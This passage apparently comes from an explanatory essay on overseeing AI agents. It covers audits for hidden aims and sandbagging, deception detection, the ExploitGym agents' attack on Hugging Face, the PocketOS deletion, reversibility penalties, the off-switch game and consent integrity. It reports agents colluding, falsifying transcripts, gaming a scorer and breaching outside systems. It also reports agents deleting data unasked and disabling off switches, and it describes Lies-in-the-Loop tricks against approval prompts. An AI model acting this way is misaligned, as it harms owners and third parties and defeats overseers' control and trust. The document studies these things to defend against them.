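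People are too slow to audit every new model this thoroughly, so Anthropic also built an automated auditor, described in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). It solved the same puzzle in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests automated auditors more widely, on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Tools that worked well on their own often didn't help the auditing agent. Overall, the agent did best with tools that only sent messages to the model, even though some other tools could look inside it.

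A model that deliberately underperforms is harder to detect when it imitates a weaker model well. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform on certain tests, and another team couldn't reliably identify them. Training on a single correct example restored these models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

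A clean audit is more reassuring if the audit would probably have found a problem. Suppose 10% of models have a bad aim, and audits never raise false alarms. If an audit finds 75% of bad aims, a clean result reduces the probability of one from 10% to 2.7%. If it finds only 13%, the probability is still 8.8%. Nobody knows the true detection rate for aims that arise by accident, and three successes by four teams on one model would be a poor basis for estimating it. An audit also can't amount to a proof because, like the other methods, it can't cover every input the model might receive.

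### Asking the model

The simplest way to learn what an agent was trying to do is to ask it, but an agent with something to hide might lie. Ordinary training can encourage lying. If a grader rewards answers that look good, a model that admits to a shortcut gets less reward.

Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, try to remove that incentive. After a model gives its main answer, they ask it for a *confession*, a separate report on whether it followed its instructions in letter and spirit. They reward the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep any reward it gained and earn more by admitting it. The method relies on it being easier to tell the truth than to produce a lie that would fool the grader.

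They trained a version of GPT-5 this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it both misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which it behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour it failed to confess is higher. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in about a fifth of those.

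A confession can include only information the model has, so the invoice agent that the thief deceived would honestly report that it had paid the supplier. The training removes one incentive to lie, but a model with its own aim could have others, such as avoiding retraining. The models in *AuditBench* deny their hidden behaviours when asked because their makers trained them to.

Some evidence suggests that what models are disposed to say about themselves is connected to how they act. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model also behaved better when nobody interrupted it. Removing related concepts, such as "honest" and "integrity", from its activations largely reversed the improvement. This suggests that a model's account of itself can draw on the same internal states that guide its actions, but it doesn't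 show that any particular account is true.

### The shortage of known deception

All these methods face a problem that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe in detail. Chughtai had also worked on the deception probes. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To find out how well a deception detector works, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.
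2. The deception that matters most is *strategic*, meaning that the model tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.
3. To label an example as strategic, researchers have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.
4. That is the very thing they can't yet establish.
5. So a detector with excellent test scores may have learned to detect something else.

It might, for example, have learned to detect a conditioned response. Smith and colleagues compare a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden with a poker player who bluffs. The dog may make its owner falsely believe that it needs the toilet, but perhaps it has only learned that whining opens the door. The poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think.

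The same ambiguity arises with a model that another team trained to summarise loan applications. The model was trained to favour applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, and so got past the monitor. It might have planned this, or it might have acquired a habit of harsh wording without representing the monitor.

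Role-play causes a similar problem. Researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a story that invites deception, as in the insider-trading test. The model may be playing its part without intending to deceive anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes. If the invoice agent's instructions state that the thief's account belongs to the supplier, the agent isn't lying when it repeats this, even if it would have said otherwise without those instructions.

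Marks and colleagues planted an aim in their model, so they knew what it was and could check the teams' answers. The model also exploited errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which is hard to explain as a collection of reflexes.

Smith and colleagues think this helps but doesn't solve the problem. Researchers know what they trained a model on, but they still have to work out what the model learned. For instance, a model trained to misbehave whenever it sees a certain phrase may have learned only a reflex. Its makers might call that reflex a hidden aim, and a detector that found the reflex might still miss a real hidden aim.

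It therefore seems best to treat finding planted aims as a minimum standard. A method that can't find a planted aim probably won't find one that nobody knows about, which is harder and is the test that matters. Smith and colleagues also accept a model's written reasoning as a sound basis for labelling examples from current models, though it may not remain so.

They recommend varying the situation to see what a suspicious behaviour depends on. Suppose the invoice agent leaves the new account number out of the request it sends to the owner. A tester could tell the agent that the owner will see the number on her screen anyway. If the agent still leaves it out, this may just be how it writes requests. If it starts including the number, it was probably taking into account what the owner would know, as one would expect of an agent that had been hiding something.

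### Reading motive from the Hugging Face records

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that would prove its success. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company unconnected to the test.

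Researchers had unusually good records for studying why the agents carried out the attack. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

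The obvious alternative is that the agents wanted to steal the answers. OpenAI gives roughly this explanation in its own technical report, which describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR's evidence includes a classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason expressed in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
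| --- | --- |
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts at the task | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records for about 30.

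Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They kept looking for ways to cheat because a paper about the test had led them to believe that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who hadn't used the specified flaw. This resembles the test based on Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, in which someone guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent stops. The agents had their flags and didn't stop, so getting the flag can't have been all they wanted. They apparently wanted the scorer to pass them.

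The models were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check transcripts, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. As with the invoice agent that trusted the thief, we can understand their behavior only by considering what they believed. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, they intended to get into Hugging Face's systems because this was a means to their end. Any harm to the company was probably a side effect.

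METR is fairly cautious about the motive, with good reason. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, and they had no time to check the classification in detail. They also found the two main motives hard to tell apart, since an agent might want records of other attempts in order to learn about the scorer. The AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attackers. These readers made several mistakes and tended to interpret the attackers' behavior charitably, and METR couldn't rule out that the readers had lied.

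The records weren't entirely reliable either. The agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, although all the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments. The agents were open about such tampering in their reasoning, which they seemed to assume the scorer wouldn't read. This makes their reasoning better evidence than usual, because they had no apparent reason to disguise it.

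Some of the agents' behavior may have come from their training more than from what they wanted at the time. OpenAI found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded the main model behind the attack for cheating and for tampering with its surroundings, and that both became more common as training went on. Attacking whatever was within reach may therefore have been partly a habit. If so, the reasons the agents wrote down explain less than they seem to. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate with other agents, so some may have treated messages on the board as instructions. Some agents accepted that they would fail their own tasks so that others could learn something, which is hard to explain if each cared only about its own score.

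The situation also affected the models' behaviour. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 198 of the 898 tasks, but 93% of those the agents discussed on the board. In OpenAI's later experiments, models were over 100 times less likely to break into outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. This suggests an intention formed under particular conditions more than a constant aim, although models might also have behaved better because they recognised the new experiments as tests.

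METR had stronger evidence about what the agents knew. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few held back from particular steps, and one refused to take part, but ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. METR searched all the transcripts and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Someone deciding whether to trust such agents might care more about how they acted on what they knew than about whether they were after the scorer or the solutions.

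The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations of such incidents to establish whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. This investigation covered neither question. Someone could test the main conclusion about motive by giving the same agents the scorer's code at the start and seeing whether they still attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI has deactivated the model that ran about 95% of the attackers, and METR never got to query it.

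## Irreversible and ruinous actions, and when an agent should ask

An owner who can't tell what her agent is trying to do, or whether a stranger has misled it, can still require it to ask her before doing anything she couldn't put right. Somebody then has to decide which actions those are. If the list is too short, the agent may do serious damage without asking, but if it covers every action, the agent will save her little work.

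### Losing the way back

Strictly speaking, an action is irreversible if it makes some state of the world impossible to reach again. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned this idea into a penalty for agents that learn by trial and reward. In its simplest form, let R(x; y) be the highest probability with which the agent could ever get from state x to state y. The *relative reachability* penalty for ending up in state s is

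d(s; s′) = (1/N) × the sum, over all states x, of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where s′ is a baseline state for comparison and N is the number of possible states. The penalty is therefore the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

Suppose a mailbox holds three emails, each either present or deleted, so it has eight possible states. From the full mailbox, the agent can reach all eight by deleting emails. After permanently deleting one email, it can reach only four, which gives a penalty of 4/8. Deleting all three leaves one reachable state and gives a penalty of 7/8. If the agent can restore deleted emails from a bin, the penalty is zero. A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, so it gives the same maximum penalty of 1 for losing one email as for losing all three. An agent that had to delete one email would then have no reason to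 spare the others.

The agent subtracts the penalty, multiplied by a constant, from its reward. Krakovna and colleagues want an agent to walk around a vase when crossing a room, but still to break eggs when its job is to make an omelette. Walking around the vase takes little extra effort, so a modest penalty is enough to make it worthwhile. An omelette requires breaking eggs, so the reward for making one outweighs the penalty.

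The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in small grid worlds. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, it rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to be smashed, since the vase would have broken anyway. Both problems went away when the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The comparison also has to project both futures forward, so that a deletion scheduled for tomorrow counts when the agent schedules it.

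Nobody could calculate this penalty exactly for a real firm, because that would require knowing how reachable each state is from every other. It's still a useful way to think about what an agent might destroy.

### Cost, time and who bears the loss

The formula gives every state equal weight and, in the form above, ignores how long or expensive the way back is. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights and costs. These matter a great deal to the owner, whose bank might be able to stop the payment to the thief within an hour but not after two weeks. Who bears the loss also matters. If the firm refuses to pay the £4,800 again to the real supplier, a loss that would have been an annoyance to the firm could put the supplier out of business. An agent that considers only its principal's interests would underrate the supplier's loss.

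The strict definition is too broad. Nobody can make a recipient unread an email, so under that definition the agent would have to ask before sending any. But if an email gives the wrong time for a meeting, a one-line correction fixes the problem. An email that accepts a supplier's new contract terms may be much harder to take back. The useful test is whether someone can repair the harm, even if they can't restore the exact earlier state.

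Leaked data is similar, except that the repair depends on what leaked. In October 2026, an intruder broke into Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, write that the intruder decrypted some customers' variables, which are settings where software often keeps passwords and keys. At most about 100,000 workspaces were affected. Railway responded in part by rotating credentials, which means replacing them so that the stolen ones stop working. Rotation can repair much of the harm from a stolen password if it happens before anyone uses the password, but it would not help if a customer's medical history leaked.

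Many small steps can add up to a loss that no single step seems to cause. Suppose the agent deletes the firm's twenty copies of its records one at a time to save space. After each of the first nineteen deletions, it could still recreate every copy from those that remain, so the penalty is zero unless the calculation allows for disk failures. The whole penalty falls on the last deletion. An agent that stopped just before it would leave the firm with one copy, and the firm would lose all its records if that disk failed.

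Waiting can be irreversible too. If the agent holds the firm's insurance bill until the owner returns from holiday, the cover may lapse, and paying later won't insure a fire that has already happened. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in using inaction as their baseline. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving safely. "Keep following the road" would be a better default, but it's hard to define one for every task. For the invoice agent, a reasonable default might be to keep paying listed suppliers on time and hold anything new.

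### Ruin and multiplication

An irreversible loss needn't be ruinous. The firm may never get its £4,800 back, but it can carry on and be more careful. Ruin leaves no chance to recover or learn, which changes how risks combine. If sₖ is the probability of surviving action k, given survival up to that point, then the probability of surviving n actions is

s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ.

An agent can't make up for one ruinous action by doing unusually well on 999 others. If it has a 99.9% chance of avoiding ruin on each action, its chance of avoiding ruin over 1,000 actions is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At fifty actions a day, it would reach 1,000 actions in less than three weeks.

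To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 actions, the agent would need a risk of about one in 100,000 on each. Showing this by testing would take about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. For ruinous actions, it's therefore much more practical to enforce a limit in ordinary software than to rely on a measured failure rate.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the decision to develop a piece of wild land. They showed that if nobody can undo the development and people will know more about the land's value later, even someone indifferent to risk should be more reluctant to build now than a comparison of average benefits suggests. Waiting has value because it keeps open the option of deciding later.

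Suppose the agent could delete an old supplier's records and save £100 in storage over the coming years, £10 of it in the first year. There is a 10% chance that a tax inspector will ask for the records within a year, and not having them would then cost £800. Deleting them now is worth 100 − 0.1 × 800, or £20 on average, which is better than keeping them forever and saving nothing. But the agent could also wait a year and delete the records only if no inspector has asked for them. This is worth 0.9 × 90, or £81 on average.

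The extra £61 depends on the agent learning something during the year and on the deletion being permanent. If the firm could restore the records whenever an inspector asked, there would be no reason to wait.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car-rental businesses manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, it lost its production database, the live one its customers relied on. Its founder, Jer Crane, posted an account of what happened on X the next day. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes it at length.

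1. Cursor, an AI coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It came across a credential that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To do so it needed a token, a secret code that lets software give Railway commands. It found one in a file unrelated to its task.
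4. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains. He didn't know that it also gave access to every other operation, including deleting volumes.
5. The agent sent a single request. Railway's software checked the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production data, and the backups stored with it seemed to be gone too.

According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Crane put the time at nine seconds.

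When he asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. It also quoted a rule it had been given against running destructive commands the user hadn't requested. If this account is right, a rule to ask before irreversible actions might not have helped much. Such a rule relies on the agent's beliefs about what its action will affect, and this agent thought it was deleting something that didn't matter.

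Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether the data could be recovered. PocketOS seemed to have lost three months of reservations, along with new customers' sign-ups.

*'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. "In contact" must refer to a later, direct conversation, since Cooper had already replied publicly to Crane's first alert. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

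In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of events such as fires and hardware failures. The deletion had also made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on screen. So the data had been recoverable all along, but its owner had good reason to think otherwise for more than a day, and recovering it couldn't restore the time the rental businesses had lost.

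Another customer had a different experience eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's help forum, antjanlaban (2026) wrote that they had used the same kind of request to delete one of two volumes and had picked the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread closed without mentioning a recovery. If Railway also had a disaster backup of that volume, the loss was permanent only because nobody used the backup.

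### Undo as a substitute for approval

At the time of the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its dashboard, but it deleted the volume immediately if software sent the command directly. Railway later extended the delay to both, and told customers on 1 May that an "overeager agent" could no longer wipe out data in one request (Railway, 2026). It also delayed the deletion of backups. If the same agent now sent the same request with the same mistaken belief, the owner would have two days to undo it.

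Crane had asked instead for a confirmation step that an agent couldn't complete by itself, such as an approval by text message. That would have worked too, if the person had read the message carefully. But confirmation takes up somebody's attention every time, including the many times when the deletion is fine, while a delay does so only when something has gone wrong. The main drawbacks of a delay are some extra storage and the wait, so it works very well for deletions. It works badly for urgent actions and can't take back information once someone has seen it.

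Abdelwahab's claim that the change means this can't happen again is too strong, because an agent could erase the records inside a database without deleting the volume, and the delay wouldn't apply. Even when it does apply, someone has to notice the deletion within 48 hours. The token's broad access was a separate problem. Railway already offered tokens limited to one project, but the one in the file had the widest access available, and Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

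Noticing the theft in time is harder for the invoice firm. It could hold every payment to a new account for 48 hours, but the theft came to light only after two weeks, when the supplier called about its money. During the hold, the firm would also have to alert someone who would know that the payment was wrong. For instance, the payment software could write to the supplier at the address already on file to say that £4,800 was about to go to a new account. The real supplier would probably object within a day.

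The rollbacks that Chan and colleagues propose have the same limit. A rollback can easily restore the firm's own records, but recovering money from a thief's account requires the cooperation of the thief's bank and may still fail.

### The expected-cost rule

Where nothing can make an action reversible, the agent has to decide whether to ask. The calculation for the changed account set the £5 cost of a phone call against a possible loss of £4,800. More generally, let p be the probability that the owner wouldn't want the action, L the loss if so, u the share of the loss that an undo would recover, q the probability that asking would catch the mistake, and c the cost of asking, including any delay. Asking is worthwhile if

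p × q × (1 − u) × L > c.

Suppose asking costs £5 and always catches a mistake, so that q = 1. With some invented but plausible numbers, the rule gives:

| Action | p | L | u | Expected saving from asking | Ask? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay £4,800 to the usual account | 1 in 10,000 | £4,800 | 0 | £0.48 | No |
| Pay £4,800 to a changed account | 1 in 20 | £4,800 | 0 | £240 | Yes |
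| Pay £60 to a changed account | 1 in 20 | £60 | 0 | £3 | No |
| Delete old records with no backup | 1 in 1,000 | £20,000 | 0 | £20 | Yes |
| Delete old records with a 48-hour undo | 1 in 1,000 | £20,000 | 90% | £2 | No |

The last two rows show how being able to undo an action can let the agent act without asking first. Making the £60 payment without asking is riskier, because a thief who discovers that small payments go through unconfirmed will send a hundred small invoices, and p will no longer be 1 in 20. The firm can address this by requiring the agent to ask once its unconfirmed payments to new accounts total, say, £100 in a month.

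Another weakness is that p is the agent's own estimate, which the thief's email is written to lower. An agent that finds the email convincing might put the chance of fraud at 1 in 10,000, calculate an expected saving of £0.48, and pay without asking. The owner is safer if the payment software decides when to ask about changed accounts, because the email's wording doesn't affect that decision.

### Where ruin breaks the rule

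The rule considers one action at a time. Suppose a firm has 1,000 jobs, each of which earns £100 but has a 0.1% chance of bankrupting the firm, a loss of £50,000. For £60 a job, the agent can ask an expert who always spots the danger. The expected loss per job is 0.001 × £50,000, or £50. This is less than the £60 fee, so under the rule the agent shouldn't ask.

But if the agent never asks, the firm has a 63% chance of going bankrupt at some point and missing out on all the remaining jobs. The firm then makes about £31,600 on average over the whole series. If the agent always asks, the firm makes about £39,900 and is certain to survive.

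The rule fails because £50,000 doesn't include what the firm would have earned later, which at the start is worth about another £40,000. Including those earnings raises the expected loss per job to about £90, and the rule then gives the right answer. So expected-cost reasoning can still work when ruin is possible, provided that the cost of ruin includes all the lost future earnings.

For some losses, nobody can put a believable figure on that future. An average may also be the wrong guide for an owner who has only one firm, because the £31,600 is averaged over many imaginary firms, most of which go bankrupt. In such cases it makes more sense to set an acceptable total risk of ruin and divide it among the agent's actions. Most actions should get a share of zero, since an agent can pay invoices without being able to empty the account.

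### The off-switch game

An agent could follow these rules because its software forces it to, but there is also an argument that a well-designed agent would want to be overruled. An agent that is cautious about irreversible actions won't necessarily want this. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents were penalized for making states less reachable than they would have been if the agents had done nothing, and they still disabled an off switch to reach their goal.

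*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. Let U be an action's value to the human. The robot can act immediately, which is worth E[U], the expected value of U; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and let the human decide.

If she is rational and knows U, she allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Letting her decide is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0,

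E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Deferring to her is therefore never worse than the better of the other two choices, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The same inequality explains why waiting is valuable in the tax example, where the inspector's visit plays the role of the human's answer.

Suppose that paying the changed account today earns a £20 discount if the notice is genuine and loses £4,800 if it isn't. With a 1% chance of fraud, paying without asking is worth 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 4,800, or −£28.20, so an agent that can't ask shouldn't pay. Asking is worth £19.80, because the owner would approve the payment only if the notice is genuine. With a 0.1% chance of fraud, asking is worth £19.98 and paying without asking is worth £15.18, so asking is still better, but only by £4.80.

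The theorem assumes that asking is free. If asking costs £5, the agent in the second case should make the payment without asking, in line with the expected-cost rule.

The human may also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch. In the invoice case, suppose the owner refuses 30% of genuine payments and approves 30% of fraudulent ones. With a 0.1% chance of fraud, asking her is then worth about £12.55, which is less than paying without asking. For an agent whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of asking is

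σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C),

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess. The left-hand term is larger if the agent is more uncertain and if her decisions depend more closely on what the action is worth. The right-hand term is what the agent would lose if she overruled it at random, as a lightning strike might.

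An overconfident agent has little reason to ask. If it is certain of U, it gains nothing from the human's answer and will defer only if it believes she never errs. The thief can exploit this, because an email that convinces the agent the account is genuine also removes its reason to check. Designers can't solve the problem by making agents as uncertain as possible, since such an agent is of little use. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, agents were most valuable when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Making them more deferential than that reduced their value, and the loss was larger when they had more actions to choose from.

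The result also depends on the agent caring about what is good for the human. An agent that only wants a shorter list of unpaid invoices gains nothing from learning that the owner would object. Even an agent with the right goal might have other ways to learn what the human wants, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it could then disable the switch, gather the information, and decide for itself.

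Later work has mostly questioned how to set up the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts it so that chance sets the action's value and only the human sees it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) calls that setting artificial and instead uses a signalling game, in which one player's moves reveal information to another.

### Learning when to ask

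The off-switch game covers a single decision. An agent that works for years should ask less as it learns what its owner wants, but it can't learn about ruinous actions by trying them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether such an agent can become both safe and self-sufficient.

In Plaut and colleagues' model, an agent faces T situations in turn. In each, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T situations. It never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, minus its own. Plaut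 and colleagues want both the regret and the share of situations in which the agent asks to approach zero as T grows.

In general this is impossible. If the share of questions approaches zero, then in the worst case the regret approaches 1, which means that the mentor would have been safe and the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe. The proof works roughly like this:

1. Represent each situation by a random number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into many equal sections.
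2. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk. Which is which varies from section to section with no pattern, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others.
3. Choose the number of sections so that it is much larger than the number of questions but much smaller than T.
4. The agent has to guess in most sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess is only slightly risky, but there are so many that the risks multiply to near-certain ruin.

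For example, suppose an agent faces a million situations divided into 10,000 sections and can ask 1,000 questions. It can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. In the others, it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. If the average risk is one in 40,000, which the construction allows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or roughly one in 77,000.

The proof relies on there being no pattern to learn. Plaut and colleagues therefore also consider cases where the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough for an agent to learn if mistakes were harmless. (The technical condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations are also sufficiently random. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns the rules in a class can fit.) Then the agent's regret and the rate at which it asks questions can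 both approach zero.

The algorithm combines two methods. To limit how often it makes mistakes, it keeps a weight for each candidate rule, sometimes asks the mentor at random, and lowers the weights of rules whose answers differed from the mentor's. It also limits how bad a mistake can be by asking the mentor whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take.

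The guarantee gets weaker as the number of measurements needed to describe a situation, n, increases. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the share of questions like T^(−1/(4n+2)). After a million situations, these expressions give:

| Measurements per situation | Regret | Share of situations in which the agent asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
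| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

These figures are worst-case upper limits, not forecasts, and the missing constants could change them a lot. But an email takes far more than ten numbers to describe, so although the theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, it doesn't give the owner a useful schedule.

An invoice agent could avoid catastrophe by never paying anyone, so avoiding catastrophe isn't enough. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to agents that also have to earn a high reward. Their agent gets a single attempt with no resets, and some actions permanently cut it off from parts of the world. They compare it with a mentor who starts from the same place, so an agent that wrecks everything on the first day loses all the reward the mentor would have earned after that.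 Some earlier definitions compared the two only from wherever the agent had ended up, so an agent that had ruined everything could still get a perfect score. Under assumptions much like those of the 2024 paper, they prove that the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both approach zero.

Both results depend heavily on the mentor. The mentor needn't be perfect, but an agent that does almost as well as a reckless mentor is still reckless. Plaut and colleagues think it may be better not to use the agent at all if there is no mentor who is almost always safe. The mentor also has to answer whenever the agent asks and follow the same policy throughout, but real people get tired and change their minds.

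The other main assumption, *local generalisation*, is that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. More exactly, the difference in safety is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The thief can break this assumption by copying, almost word for word, an email about a genuine change of bank that the owner once approved. An agent that sees only the text will see two nearly identical situations, so it won't ask, and the action that was safe the first time will lose £4,800. The assumption could hold again if the agent's description of the situation included whether anyone had phoned the supplier.

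## What makes a human confirmation effective

An agent can ask the owner about exactly the right payment and still send her money to the thief. Whether asking protects her depends on four conditions:

1. Software outside the model enforces the gate, so the payment can't run before she answers.
2. She sees the true action, not a description that the agent or the thief wrote.
3. The payment that runs is the one she approved.
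4. She has the time and knowledge to judge it, and the power to refuse.

The rule for deciding when an agent should ask included q, the probability that asking would catch a mistake. The examples for that rule assumed q was 1, but in practice q depends on these conditions, and measurements suggest it is often far lower.

### A rule that existed only in the context

Summer Yue's rule that OpenClaw should wait for her approval was only text in the model's context. Once the rule dropped out, the agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026). A screenshot on Willison's weblog (2026) shows the agent preparing a "nuclear option", trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list, while Yue asked what was going on.

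The mail service had no record of Yue's rule, so it carried out valid commands from an agent with permission to delete. A more obedient model might not have helped, since no model can follow an instruction that has disappeared from its context. If the service had held each deletion until Yue approved it on a separate page, she would have faced a long queue of requests but lost no emails when the rule disappeared.

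Casper and Mindermann describe three safeguards in OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent. Operator asks the user before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand control back so that a person can change the details of an action. This would suit the invoice firm, because the owner could correct the account number instead of having to choose between paying the thief and paying nobody.

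Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, propose moving the confirmation check into the operating system. Before an agent starts, it submits a manifest listing what it needs to do and where a human must confirm, for instance before it transfers funds. The system then builds an environment that contains only the functions in the manifest. An agent that did not declare payments would have no payment function to call, even if a stranger's email persuaded it to try to make one.

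### Approving the thief's description

Even a gate that holds every payment wouldn't protect the owner if the thief's email led the agent to leave the new account out of the confirmation request.

In what security researchers call a *Lies-in-the-Loop* attack, someone who influences the agent gets it to write a misleading summary, pad the request until the dangerous part is off the screen, or encode a command so that the user can't read it. The attacker can also wait for approval and then swap in a different action.

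Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls the missing property *consent integrity*. The idea comes from digital signatures and from hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, which show a transaction on their own small screen in case the computer they are plugged into is lying. A system has consent integrity if it meets these requirements for every consequential action:

- *Truthful rendering.* Trusted software produces the description from the action itself, not from anything the agent says about it.
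- *Faithfulness.* The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go and what the action will destroy.
- *Trusted path.* The agent can't draw on the approval screen, cover it or answer it.
- *Binding.* No other action can run under that approval.

In the invoice case, this could work as follows:

1. The agent requests a payment of £4,800 to the thief's account and adds its reassuring note.
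2. A mediator, which is ordinary software between the agent and the bank, stops the request and reads the amount and account number from it.
3. The mediator compares the account with the supplier list. It sends a message to the owner's phone: "£4,800 to an account that is not on your supplier list." If it includes the agent's note at all, it labels the note as the agent's claim.
4. The owner answers in an app that the agent can't operate.
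5. If she approves, the mediator stores a hash of the request. A later request with a different account or amount would have a different hash, so the mediator would refuse it.

She needs the comparison with the supplier list because she can learn almost nothing from an account number alone. Weng regards this translation of low-level actions into terms a person can understand as the main technical problem. It is easy for payments but harder for coding agents, which run commands such as `python3 setup.py`. That command looks routine, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that it authorises whatever code is in the file.

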